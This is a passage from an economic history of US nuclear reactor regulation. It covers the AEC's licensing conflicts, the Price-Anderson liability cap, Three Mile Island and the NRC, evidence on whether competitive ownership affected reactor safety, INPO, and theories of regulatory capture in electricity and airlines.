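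The stronger criticism of the Commission is that it wanted a success for its programme, so it overrode its best source of independent advice and tried to keep that advice from the people it affected. The pressure came from politicians who wanted faster results, whereas an airline in a fare war might cut corners to survive. The outcome doesn't show that the Commission was right to grant the permit, since a careless decision can still end well, and one partial melt doesn't prove that the advisers' particular worries were correct.

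Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the atomic energy committee, had his staff consider whether to move safety regulation to a separate agency. They advised against it because enough qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. But they proposed making the advisory committee permanent, publishing its reports and holding a public hearing on every reactor. The Commission disliked all three ideas but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

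### A limit on liability

That bill was the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers were willing to cover up to $60 million of damage to the public per reactor, more coverage than any other American industry could buy. But a Commission study published in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, far more than the insurance would cover. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress acted.

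The Act added $500 million of government cover, bringing the total to $560 million. Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, mainly to avoid giving industry an unlimited guarantee. Victims could not recover more than the total unless Congress voted more money, so in the study's worst case they would have received about 8 cents for each dollar of property damage.

Economists would expect a limit like this to make companies less careful, because they no longer bear the full cost of an accident, although a reactor's owner also stands to lose the reactor. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, tried to work out how much the liability rules mattered. By then Congress had replaced most of the government's cover with a pool, into which owners would pay up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident at any reactor. With about 100 reactors and $160 million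 of private insurance, total cover was about $660 million.

Dubin and Rothwell modelled a company deciding when to install new safety equipment that regulators had ordered without a deadline. The equipment would cost $17 million at first, but half of that cost would fall by 10 percent a year, so waiting would save money. Installing it would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 percent to 0.027 percent. They compared charging every owner the same amount for the pool with giving a discount to owners who had installed the equipment.

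| Largest payment per reactor | Years of delay if all owners pay the same | Years of delay with a 30% discount for installing |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.64 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 0.54 |

Raising the payment from $5 million to $105 million shortens the delay by less than five months if everyone pays the same, because an owner mostly pays for accidents at other owners' reactors. Under the model's assumptions, 100 reactors together have about a 3 percent chance of an accident each year, so a $105 million payment costs each owner about $3 million a year on average. Installing the equipment makes just one reactor safer, so it reduces this cost by only about $3,000. A 30 percent discount would save the owner more than $900,000.

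In this model, the size of the cap, which the Act's critics usually focus on, matters less than whether risky plants pay more than safe ones. Congress raised the payment to $63 million in 1988 but still charged every reactor the same amount.

Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy had objected in 1986 that engineers and financial analysts can't make such fine calculations about safety. Dubin and Rothwell replied that managers may respond to incentives without being able to explain their reasons. They also found that companies whose plants had more breakdowns and operator errors installed one of the new systems sooner, as the model predicts. But that may be because regulators pushed those companies harder. The model also assumes that companies can't pass the payments on to customers, so it may overstate the incentives.

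Economists also disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. In a 1990 paper, Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the estimate in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Nobody can settle this without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In the 1980s private insurers charged about $800,000 a year per reactor. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that this premium implied a risk some thirty times higher than the regulator's estimate, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to administer.

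The law's biggest effect was probably to make the nuclear industry possible. Tomain and Burton note in *Nuclear Transition* (1987) that the Supreme Court accepted this in 1978. Without some limit on liability, companies would have built fewer reactors or waited until they could show insurers that the plants were safe.

### Competition between reactor makers

Reactor makers, unlike the power companies they sold to, had to compete for customers and couldn't make those customers cover their losses. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. People called this a "turnkey" contract because the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to create a market, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they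 stopped offering these contracts.

The strategy worked, helped by concern about air pollution from coal plants.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The makers also promised that bigger plants would be cheaper per unit of power. The largest reactors with any operating history produced about 200 megawatts. Oyster Creek was designed to produce 515 megawatts, and before it opened in 1969 the Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

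Safety became harder to guarantee as reactors grew. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because fission products keep decaying. A plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after shutdown. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, this heat could melt the core. Experts had trusted the containment buildings of small reactors to hold the radiation even if the core melted. But the makers had not enlarged these buildings in proportion to the reactors, and in 1967 a Commission task force concluded that a melted core might break through. Protection now depended on hardly tested emergency systems that would pump water into the core before it melted.

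This is the best evidence from the early nuclear industry that competition can harm safety. Two companies competing for orders sold plants far beyond anyone's experience. But they needed buyers willing to take that risk. A power company that had to compete for its own customers might have been more reluctant to buy an unproven design, because it couldn't count on those customers to pay if the design failed. Tomain and Burton similarly argue that making customers share the later losses on abandoned plants encouraged too much investment.

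The Commission could have limited the size of reactors until smaller ones had run for a few years, without also limiting how many companies could sell reactors. Instead it tried to keep up with its licensing and inspection workload, which grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

### How one design won

Both companies sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 article that this design became dominant largely because of early government choices, and that it may not have been the best.

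The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water. When the government decided to build a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the Navy's team and adapted their design. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Engineers learned from each light-water plant how to build the next one more cheaply, so buyers had more reason to choose light water again. Engineers had fewer chances to improve reactors that used gas or heavy water. American subsidies helped spread light-water reactors to Europe, and France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors in 1969.

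Cowan's account of how light water gained its lead is convincing. It is harder to show that another design would have been better or safer, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have developed with the same money and practice. Canada stayed with heavy water and Britain with gas for decades, and neither ended up with an obviously superior industry. Using one basic design also has a safety advantage, since what engineers learn at one plant applies to many others. But the plants can also all share a flaw, as AT&T discovered with its identical switches. The six government plants that Gore and Holifield proposed would have cost a lot, but they might have produced the evidence for a better choice.

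### The emergency-cooling hearings

By the late 1960s the Commission's main safety question was whether emergency cooling would work. The Commission had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but poor management and design changes delayed it. The Commission also moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to its favourite programme, the breeder reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran a small preliminary experiment. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The result showed that the Commission's methods for predicting what would happen were unreliable. It didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches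 long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water took a different path.

The Commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971 it hurriedly issued temporary rules that limited how hot reactors could run, which would force some plants to reduce their power. Critics, led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the rules inadequate, and some scientists in the Commission's own laboratories had similar doubts.

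The Commission then held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972, filled 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony. The final rule made what Walker calls "small but important revisions" to the temporary one.

The large test reactor did not run its first major cooling experiments until the late 1970s, when the core stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The Commission was probably right that emergency cooling would work, but it had no good evidence when it licensed dozens of plants. A regulator with no programme to protect would have had less reason to hide a bad test or to take money from safety research. The hearings improved the rules because outsiders could finally question the Commission's experts.

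### The split and Three Mile Island

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Our History*. Critics compared the existing arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

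On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had focused on large broken pipes, but this accident began with a small fault and got worse because people misunderstood it. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and nobody had made sure the operators in Pennsylvania learned from it.

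President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing plants rather than on making sure they ran safely. It also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top", which isn't surprising, since the NRC had inherited many of the AEC's staff and habits. The plant had also received its construction permit years before the split. Three Mile Island therefore shows that separating promotion from regulation didn't quickly change how regulators worked, but it can't show whether the separation helped in the long run.

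The Three Mile Island accident changed the regulator more than the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission had. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed inspectors at every plant, tightened training requirements and paid more attention to small failures. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Plant operators complained that the many new requirements distracted them from running their reactors safely.

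The accident was also very expensive for the plant's owner, General Public Utilities. State regulators let the company charge customers for replacement power but removed the plant from its rate base, so shareholders earned nothing on it. They also earned nothing on the undamaged reactor next door until it restarted in 1985. The cleanup cost about $1 billion. A regulated monopoly could lose a great deal from an accident, even though its customers couldn't switch to another supplier.

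### A new mandate, 2024–26

Congress has since moved the NRC some way back towards promoting nuclear power. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the agency to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Since January 2025 the statement has described the NRC as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to rewrite its rules and meet licensing deadlines. He later fired one of its commissioners.

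In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) suggests it may be the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from Energy Department and military reactors. Applicants must still meet the NRC's own safety requirements and explain how their plant differs from the one tested (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

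The NRC still doesn't build reactors or pay companies to build them, so it has less of a stake in their success than the old Commission had. Longstreth and colleagues want more nuclear power and support many of the reforms, but they warn that sweeping changes could damage public trust in the agency's independence.

In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Fermi reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. A design as unfamiliar as Fermi's was in 1956 should still get a review, but the NRC could overrule the committee, as the old Commission did.

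## Did reactors become less safe when their owners had to compete?

At the end of 1998, utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States, and nearly all of them sold power at regulated prices. As states restructured their electricity markets, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices, most of them by 2002. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, while others expected them to run the plants better. The NRC applied the same safety rules to all the reactors, so economists could compare the reactors that changed owners with those that didn't.

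The sold reactors had no more malfunctions than before, and perhaps fewer. But that tells us much less about the risk of a disaster.

### More power from the same reactors

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by about 10 percent at the sold reactors, mainly because outages became shorter. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

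It seems unlikely that the buyers picked the reactors with the most room to improve. In a 2011 version of the study, Davis and Wolfram pointed out that in every state except Michigan, either all of the reactors changed hands or none did. A better objection is that ten reactors had been out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of these were later sold. Some of their recovery would probably have happened anyway. When Davis and Wolfram allowed for these outages, the gain was somewhat smaller but still large.

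The sales also left fewer companies running more reactors each, and three companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists and copy what works from one plant to another. But this consolidation explained little of the gain, so the change in how owners earned money seems to have mattered more.

The new owners also appear to have cut more jobs. At the six sold plants that had data, employment fell by 18 percent between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 utility-owned plants. Critics of competition had expected this kind of saving to make reactors less safe.

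### Did malfunctions increase?

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested that prediction with several measures, including "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and workers' exposure to radiation. Hausman compared the change at sold reactors after the sale with that at unsold reactors over the same period. This comparison accounts for nationwide trends, but not for other changes at the sold reactors around the same time, such as recovery from the long outages of the 1990s.

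The published paper concludes that safety "improved". In the more cautious 2011 version, Hausman wrote that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased". In a later summary for general readers, Hausman called the estimates "noisy", because unsafe events are rare, and described the record at the competitive plants as "if anything, better". These statements are compatible because the best estimates show an improvement, and the doubt is mostly about whether it was real, not whether safety got worse. Davis and Wolfram's 2011 version also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after the sales. That decrease could have been due to chance, but the data rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent.

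The sold reactors also ran for more hours. A reactor that runs for 10 percent more hours with the same number of malfunctions has about 9 percent fewer malfunctions per hour.

The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal. An improvement that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition made reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not find that competition made reactors more dangerous, so the more cautious conclusion is that it did no measurable harm.

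None of these studies could measure the risk of a meltdown. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of melting down each year, and selling it multiplies that chance by ten. There would still be a 62 percent chance that 48 sold reactors would run for ten years without a meltdown. Hausman therefore had to assume that reactors with fewer everyday malfunctions also have a lower risk of disaster. The assumption is reasonable, since the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve, but there have been too few disasters to test it.

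### When safety pays for itself

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Davis and Wolfram calculated that a typical plant with two reactors brings in about $120,000 for each extra hour it operates and spends only about $14,000 of that on fuel. At those prices, a 30-day shutdown of one reactor costs an owner in a competitive market about $38 million in lost profit. A price-regulated utility has to replace the missing power, but its customers usually pay for the replacement.

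Hausman suggests that safety held up because a plant earns nothing when it breaks down or the NRC orders it to close, which gives a competitive owner a reason to maintain it well. The table uses invented figures to show how far this incentive goes, assuming that each safety measure costs the owner $2 million a year.

| | Better maintenance | Extra protection against a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Cuts the yearly chance of a 30-day shutdown from 10 to 3 percent | Cuts the yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
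| Owner's loss if the event happens | $38 million | $5 billion |
| Total loss, including the public's | $38 million | $200 billion |
| Owner's average saving per year | $2.7 million | $250,000 |
| Total average saving per year | $2.7 million | $10 million |

The owner will pay for the maintenance without being told to. The protection against a meltdown is worth five times its cost when the benefits to all of society are counted, but the benefit to the owner is only an eighth of the cost, partly because the Price-Anderson Act limits what the owner would have to pay victims. So only a regulator can make the owner install it. Hausman accepts this, and adds that even the incentive for ordinary maintenance depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down unsafe plants.

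The high cost of a shutdown can also make an owner less careful. It gives the owner a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to keep the reactor running after a fault appears. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, worried about this because wholesale prices in Texas had reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million an hour. Taylor and Wolak thought a price-regulated owner would be less likely to push a plant beyond its safe limits because it would get no such windfall.

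Something similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without a price spike. In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the reactor to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could check it for cracks. Its owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the cooling water. Ohio had opened its retail electricity market to competition in 2001, but FirstEnergy's regulated utilities still owned the reactor, so the problem can't be blamed entirely on either competition or regulation.

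Reactor owners also did unusually well under competition in the years that economists studied. An owner that spent $7 on fuel to make power worth $60 had very large operating profits to protect, whereas critics of airline deregulation had worried about thin profits. Hausman warned that the results might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has little future profit to lose. Cheap natural gas later pushed down power prices, and in 2013 Dominion closed its Kewaunee reactor in Wisconsin because the plant was unprofitable.

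### Warnings from other industries

While many of the sales were still under way, the NRC commissioned outside contractors to study how competition affects safety. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) examined US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power. It concluded that competition was compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also helped production, but that safety "cannot be taken for granted".

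Both possibilities occurred on American railways. After deregulation, the railways spent five times as much on track maintenance and employed half as many people. Many aspects of safety improved, especially those related to track condition. But federal investigators named fatigue and inadequate staffing as contributing factors in major accidents.

In Britain, nuclear companies cut so many jobs after restructuring and privatization that the safety regulator worried about lost experience and too much reliance on contractors. It began requiring companies to get approval before major organizational changes. The regulator had also hired extra staff in advance, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration before airline deregulation.

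The contractors' job was to look for possible harms, so their study is more useful as a list of things to watch than as an estimate of the overall effect. They also warned against expecting American reactors to do as well as the other industries, because those industries had been lucky in some ways. For example, subsidies had protected the British nuclear companies' finances.

### Cost-cutting at Millstone

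Critics of competition had a more direct example in Connecticut. In the mid-1980s Northeast Utilities, New England's largest electric company, set out to become the region's cheapest supplier before competition arrived. Its reactors were expensive to run, so it cut spending on their operation and maintenance. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, describe a decade in which breakdowns became more serious and the NRC intervened more often, while the company's earnings, share price and executive pay rose. The executives' bonuses depended on short-term income.

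By 1996 all three reactors at the company's Millstone station were shut and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest ever. According to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, the NRC accused the company of managing arrogantly, discriminating against employees who reported safety lapses and repeatedly failing to fix known problems. Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* reported that the company later pleaded guilty to 25 federal violations, including falsifying the credentials of control room operators.

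The fine was trivial, since at the prices used above one idle reactor loses that much profit in less than two days. The shutdown was a larger penalty, but the threat of it had not deterred managers who earned bonuses for cutting costs. The NRC had also been lenient. Since 1990 it had given Millstone 15 waivers from safety rules, more than any other nuclear station, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*.

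Bruce Kenyon, whom the company hired to lead the recovery, denied that cost-cutting had caused the poor performance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he found low standards, poorly maintained equipment and a badly damaged relationship between managers and employees. Kenyon had not made the cuts, so he wasn't defending his own decisions. But tight budgets can contribute to all these problems, and MacAvoy and Rosenthal's account is hard to dismiss.

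Northeast Utilities was a regulated monopoly throughout, so its record shows what a company may do while preparing for competition. However, regulated companies also gain from cutting maintenance between rate cases. The worst years of Millstone's two surviving reactors came before Dominion bought them in 2001, which may make the competitive period look better by comparison.

### An inspectorate run by the industry

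American reactor owners also had their own inspectors. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every nuclear utility joined. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." The companies had realized that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

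INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using its own staff and experts borrowed from other companies. It also analyses incidents and tells every member what went wrong. That could have helped at Three Mile Island, where the operators had not learned from a similar fault in Ohio.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, so it relies on pressure. Taylor and Wolak describe an annual meeting at which its president showed the chief executives how each company ranked. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". The ratings also affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. At first INPO sent its inspection reports to every company, but the inspectors softened their language to avoid embarrassing the owners. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the criticism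 franker but keeps it from the public.

INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. The managers resisted INPO's advice through several inspections, until an industry panel criticized them so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. The NRC had added to the pressure by ordering the plant to shut in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

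Reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in the 1980s to less than one in the 2000s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every American plant belonged to it, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC had tightened its rules at the same time. INPO failed to prevent the decline at Millstone or the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

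### Did INPO depend on a lack of competition?

When INPO began, its members had separate territories. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania, and its own customers usually paid for its improvements, which must have made cooperation easier. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for oil companies but expected it to be harder to run. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that oil companies used more varied technology and that their executives worried about protecting proprietary techniques.

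INPO's members kept inspecting each other's plants after competition arrived, and its index of plant performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004, while dozens of reactors changed hands. The index is imperfect evidence because INPO compiled it and it counts output as well as safety. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether competition made members less frank with each other.

Some signs suggest that owners gained more reason to keep know-how to themselves. Exelon, the largest reactor owner, marketed its "Exelon way" of running plants and said that others would find its success hard to copy. During the 2000s, output kept rising at the sold reactors but was flat at the rest. This may be because the best methods were not spreading, or because the regulated owners had less reason to adopt them.

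Reactor owners also compete less fiercely with each other than companies in most industries do. Gas and coal plants usually set the market price, so a company loses very little by helping another keep its reactor running. If the other company's reactor melts down, the first company could lose its whole nuclear business. INPO's survival is therefore weak evidence that such cooperation would last in industries where a company can use the knowledge that would make its rivals safer to win customers from them.

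## Were these regimes created for the public or for the protected firms?

Many of the protected companies had asked for protection. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, campaigned for state regulation for years. AT&T's president accepted regulation in return for a single national system, and the airlines' trade association lobbied for the 1938 Act. Economists have long disagreed about whether laws like these mainly served the public or the firms. Airline regulation best fits the view that they served the firms, while the nuclear monopoly of 1946 hardly fits it. The evidence on electricity is still disputed.

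### Two explanations

The older view is that governments regulate because markets fail. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, wrote that this view assumed that markets work very badly when left alone and that regulation costs almost nothing. If it were right, governments would mainly regulate industries that are prone to monopoly or that harm outsiders, but some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments also controlled trucking, taxis and stockbroking, where many firms could compete. And nobody had explained how a general wish for better markets turned into votes for a particular law.

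In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler explained why regulation might instead serve the protected firms. Suppose a rule takes $100 million a year from 10 million customers and gives it to five companies. Each customer loses $10, too little to justify studying the issue, while each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He expected them to prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, which would attract newcomers who wanted a share. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

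Some political scientists had proposed a different version, in which an honest agency gradually falls under the influence of the firms it regulates. Posner thought this failed to explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency couldn't have stopped Congress from creating it, or why customers would never manage to take one over.

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) argued that a regulator who wants political support will not give everything to one side. Suppose a monopolist spends $20 to make each unit. It could sell 80 units at $20 each, and it loses one sale for every dollar it adds to the price.

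| Price | Company's profit | Customers' gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $3,200 |
| $30 | $700 | $2,450 |
| $50 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| $60 | $1,600 | $800 |

The company would like to charge $60. But raising the price from $50 to $60 brings it only $100 and costs customers $450, so the regulator would anger many people to please the company slightly. Raising the price from $20 to $30 brings the company $700 and costs customers $750, which may be a good trade for a politician if the company is better organized. In symbols, the regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise support *M*(*p*, *π*), where *π* is the company's profit. At the best price,

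(∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*) = −∂*M*/∂*p*

so the support gained from a little more profit just equals the support lost from a slightly higher price. At the monopoly price, d*π*/d*p* is zero. The last increase therefore gains the regulator nothing and still loses votes, and the regulator stops short of it.

Peltzman's model also suggests that regulators will protect producers more in depressions and customers more in booms. It helps explain why governments regulated both electric companies, which tended towards monopoly, and airlines, which didn't. In the model, a politician gains most by moving the price when it starts near either the monopoly level or the competitive level.

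| | Regulation to correct monopoly | Capture by the industry | Peltzman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lobbies | Customers and reformers | The firms | Several groups |
| Prices before | High | Low | Either |
| Prices after | Lower | Higher | Between the competitive and monopoly levels |
| Profits after | Lower | Higher | Higher or lower, but below a monopolist's |

These predictions are hard to test. If the market's failure is destructive competition rather than monopoly, even a public-spirited regulator would raise prices, so higher prices alone don't prove capture. Posner admitted that the economic theory was still "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Peltzman's version is more realistic than Stigler's but even harder to refute, because it predicts a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, and almost any price falls in that range.

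### Insull's campaign

On June 7, 1898, Insull told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade group, that competition made electricity more expensive (reprinted in Bradley 2010, *The Insull Speech of 1898*). He argued that competition "frightens the investor", so companies have to pay more interest, which was by far their largest cost. The competitors then merge anyway, he said, and customers pay for both the duplicate equipment and the expensive loans. He proposed giving one company the exclusive right to serve each territory, with public bodies setting its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He was asking for cheaper capital and a secure market, and did not claim that competition was dangerous.

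Most of Insull's fellow executives were unconvinced. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley 1996) describes how the threat of city ownership changed their minds. The number of city-owned electric systems rose from 728 in 1900 to 1,534 in 1910, mostly in small towns. In 1907 a committee led by Insull warned that the public would demand more city ownership unless the companies accepted regulation, and the association adopted its report as the lesser evil.

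The National Civic Federation, which brought together business, labour and academics, reached a similar conclusion the same year. John Commons, a University of Wisconsin economist who worked on its study, then drafted the Wisconsin law that other states copied. By 1915, 33 states had commissions with power over electricity.

Bradley, a free-market advocate, argues that companies drove this movement and that customers had little to complain about. In Chicago the price of electricity fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, and in 1907 some 45 firms had the legal right to sell it there. Bradley asks why Insull's company needed a law to keep competitors out if it could supply the city more cheaply than anyone else.

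Bradley probably understates the public's role. In Wisconsin, for example, customers already hated their utilities. A low-cost company might also want legal protection from people who had no intention of competing. In Chicago, politicians could create a company on paper, give it the right to string wires and wait for Insull to buy it out. The economist Gregg Jarrell found many cases in which a city licensed a competitor that never built anything. Bradley takes this as evidence that competition didn't waste much equipment, but it could equally be evidence of extortion.

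### Which states regulated first?

Stigler and Claire Friedland carried out the first well-known statistical test in 1962. They compared electricity prices in states with and without commissions and found no significant difference, which surprised economists who had assumed that regulators held prices down. Their study did more than any other to discredit the public-interest view. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) reports that Friedland later found the study had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten. Chicago Booth, the business school where Stigler taught, puts the implied price cut at about a fourth. The corrected effect was only marginally significant, but it is some evidence for the public-interest view.

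Another problem was that the states without commissions had regulation too. Their utilities operated under contracts with cities, which often controlled prices. Jarrell (1978), in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry*, therefore asked which states replaced city control with state control first. If legislators were trying to stop monopoly pricing, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Jarrell found the opposite. In 1912, utilities in the states that regulated early charged 46 percent less than utilities elsewhere, earned 38 percent less gross profit and produced 23 percent more power. By 1917 their prices and profits had risen relative to those in the other states. (Electricity was getting cheaper nationally, so Lyon and Wilson describe the result as prices falling more slowly.)

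This looks like capture, since companies facing tough competition got relief from it. But higher prices might also have been necessary to attract investment. Once a company had built a power station, a city could demand bribes or force down the company's prices, and many states let cities set prices on their own when a contract ran out. A state commission might have reassured investors who feared this.

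Several economists have found evidence for that account. George Priest read the old city contracts and found that they resembled state regulation more than Jarrell had assumed, so the move to state regulation may have been less drastic than it looks. In *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, Knittel (2006) found that states adopted regulation earlier where generating capacity was short and fewer homes had electricity, which suggests that residents wanted more electricity. Industry and coal mining were also strong in those states, so residents weren't the only ones with an interest. In *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, Neufeld (2008) found that protecting existing investment explained the data better than creating monopoly profits did. States with more capacity per person, where corrupt cities had more to exploit, adopted regulation earlier.

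Knittel's and Neufeld's findings can both be right, even though Knittel links early regulation to too little capacity and Neufeld links it to a lot of capacity. A heavily industrial state can have many power stations and still not have enough.

Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* objects that even if cities were the problem, a state could have protected several competing utilities from them without creating a monopoly. Moving control to the state also didn't end corruption. Econlib (2007) summarises research which found that corruption persisted under every arrangement, taking the form of jobs for political supporters under city ownership and favours for the industry under state regulation.

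Lyon and Wilson tried to settle the question by looking at investment. Companies should have built more if commissions reassured investors, but less if commissions let companies charge monopoly prices, because they would have sold less electricity and needed fewer power stations. Lyon and Wilson used census data from 1902 to 1937 to compare how fast private companies added capacity before and after each state's change to commission regulation, allowing for lasting differences between states.

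Investment fell under state regulation. In states without it, private capacity had been growing by about 120 percent every five years on average, and their main estimate is that regulation cut this growth rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was greatest in fast-growing states. They calculate that by 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity without regulation, and California 195 percent more.

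The California figure is hard to believe. It compounds an uncertain estimate over many years, and by the 1930s few states without a commission remained for comparison. By 1940 there were only eight, most of them rural. The simplest version of the test, which did not allow for lasting differences between states, showed no significant effect. Some of the fall in investment might also have been a saving, if companies that no longer had to compete needed fewer duplicate power stations. But Lyon and Wilson also found that output grew more slowly, which less duplication wouldn't explain.

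Treating the result as proof of capture also depends on Lyon and Wilson's assumption that a generous regulator leads companies to build less, as in Averch and Johnson's model. The rate cases since 1980 suggest the opposite. The drop in investment is therefore better evidence that state regulation failed to encourage building than that companies had captured the regulators. Jarrell's results on prices and profits remain the strongest evidence for capture.

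Companies didn't always get what they wanted from the commissions. Insull noted with satisfaction that the commissions had approved about 90 percent of requests for price increases in 1917, but he later declared regulation in Illinois to be in crisis because politicians were demanding price cuts. This fits Peltzman's model well, since the regulator Insull had obtained also had to answer to his customers.

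### The airlines' law

The airlines lobbied more openly than the electric companies. Fourteen of them founded the Air Transport Association in 1936, and its president, Edgar Gorrell, pressed Congress for a law that would control entry and prices. Gorrell said investors had already lost about half the money they had put into the industry. According to Posner, the airlines supported the law because they considered unregulated competition "excessive".

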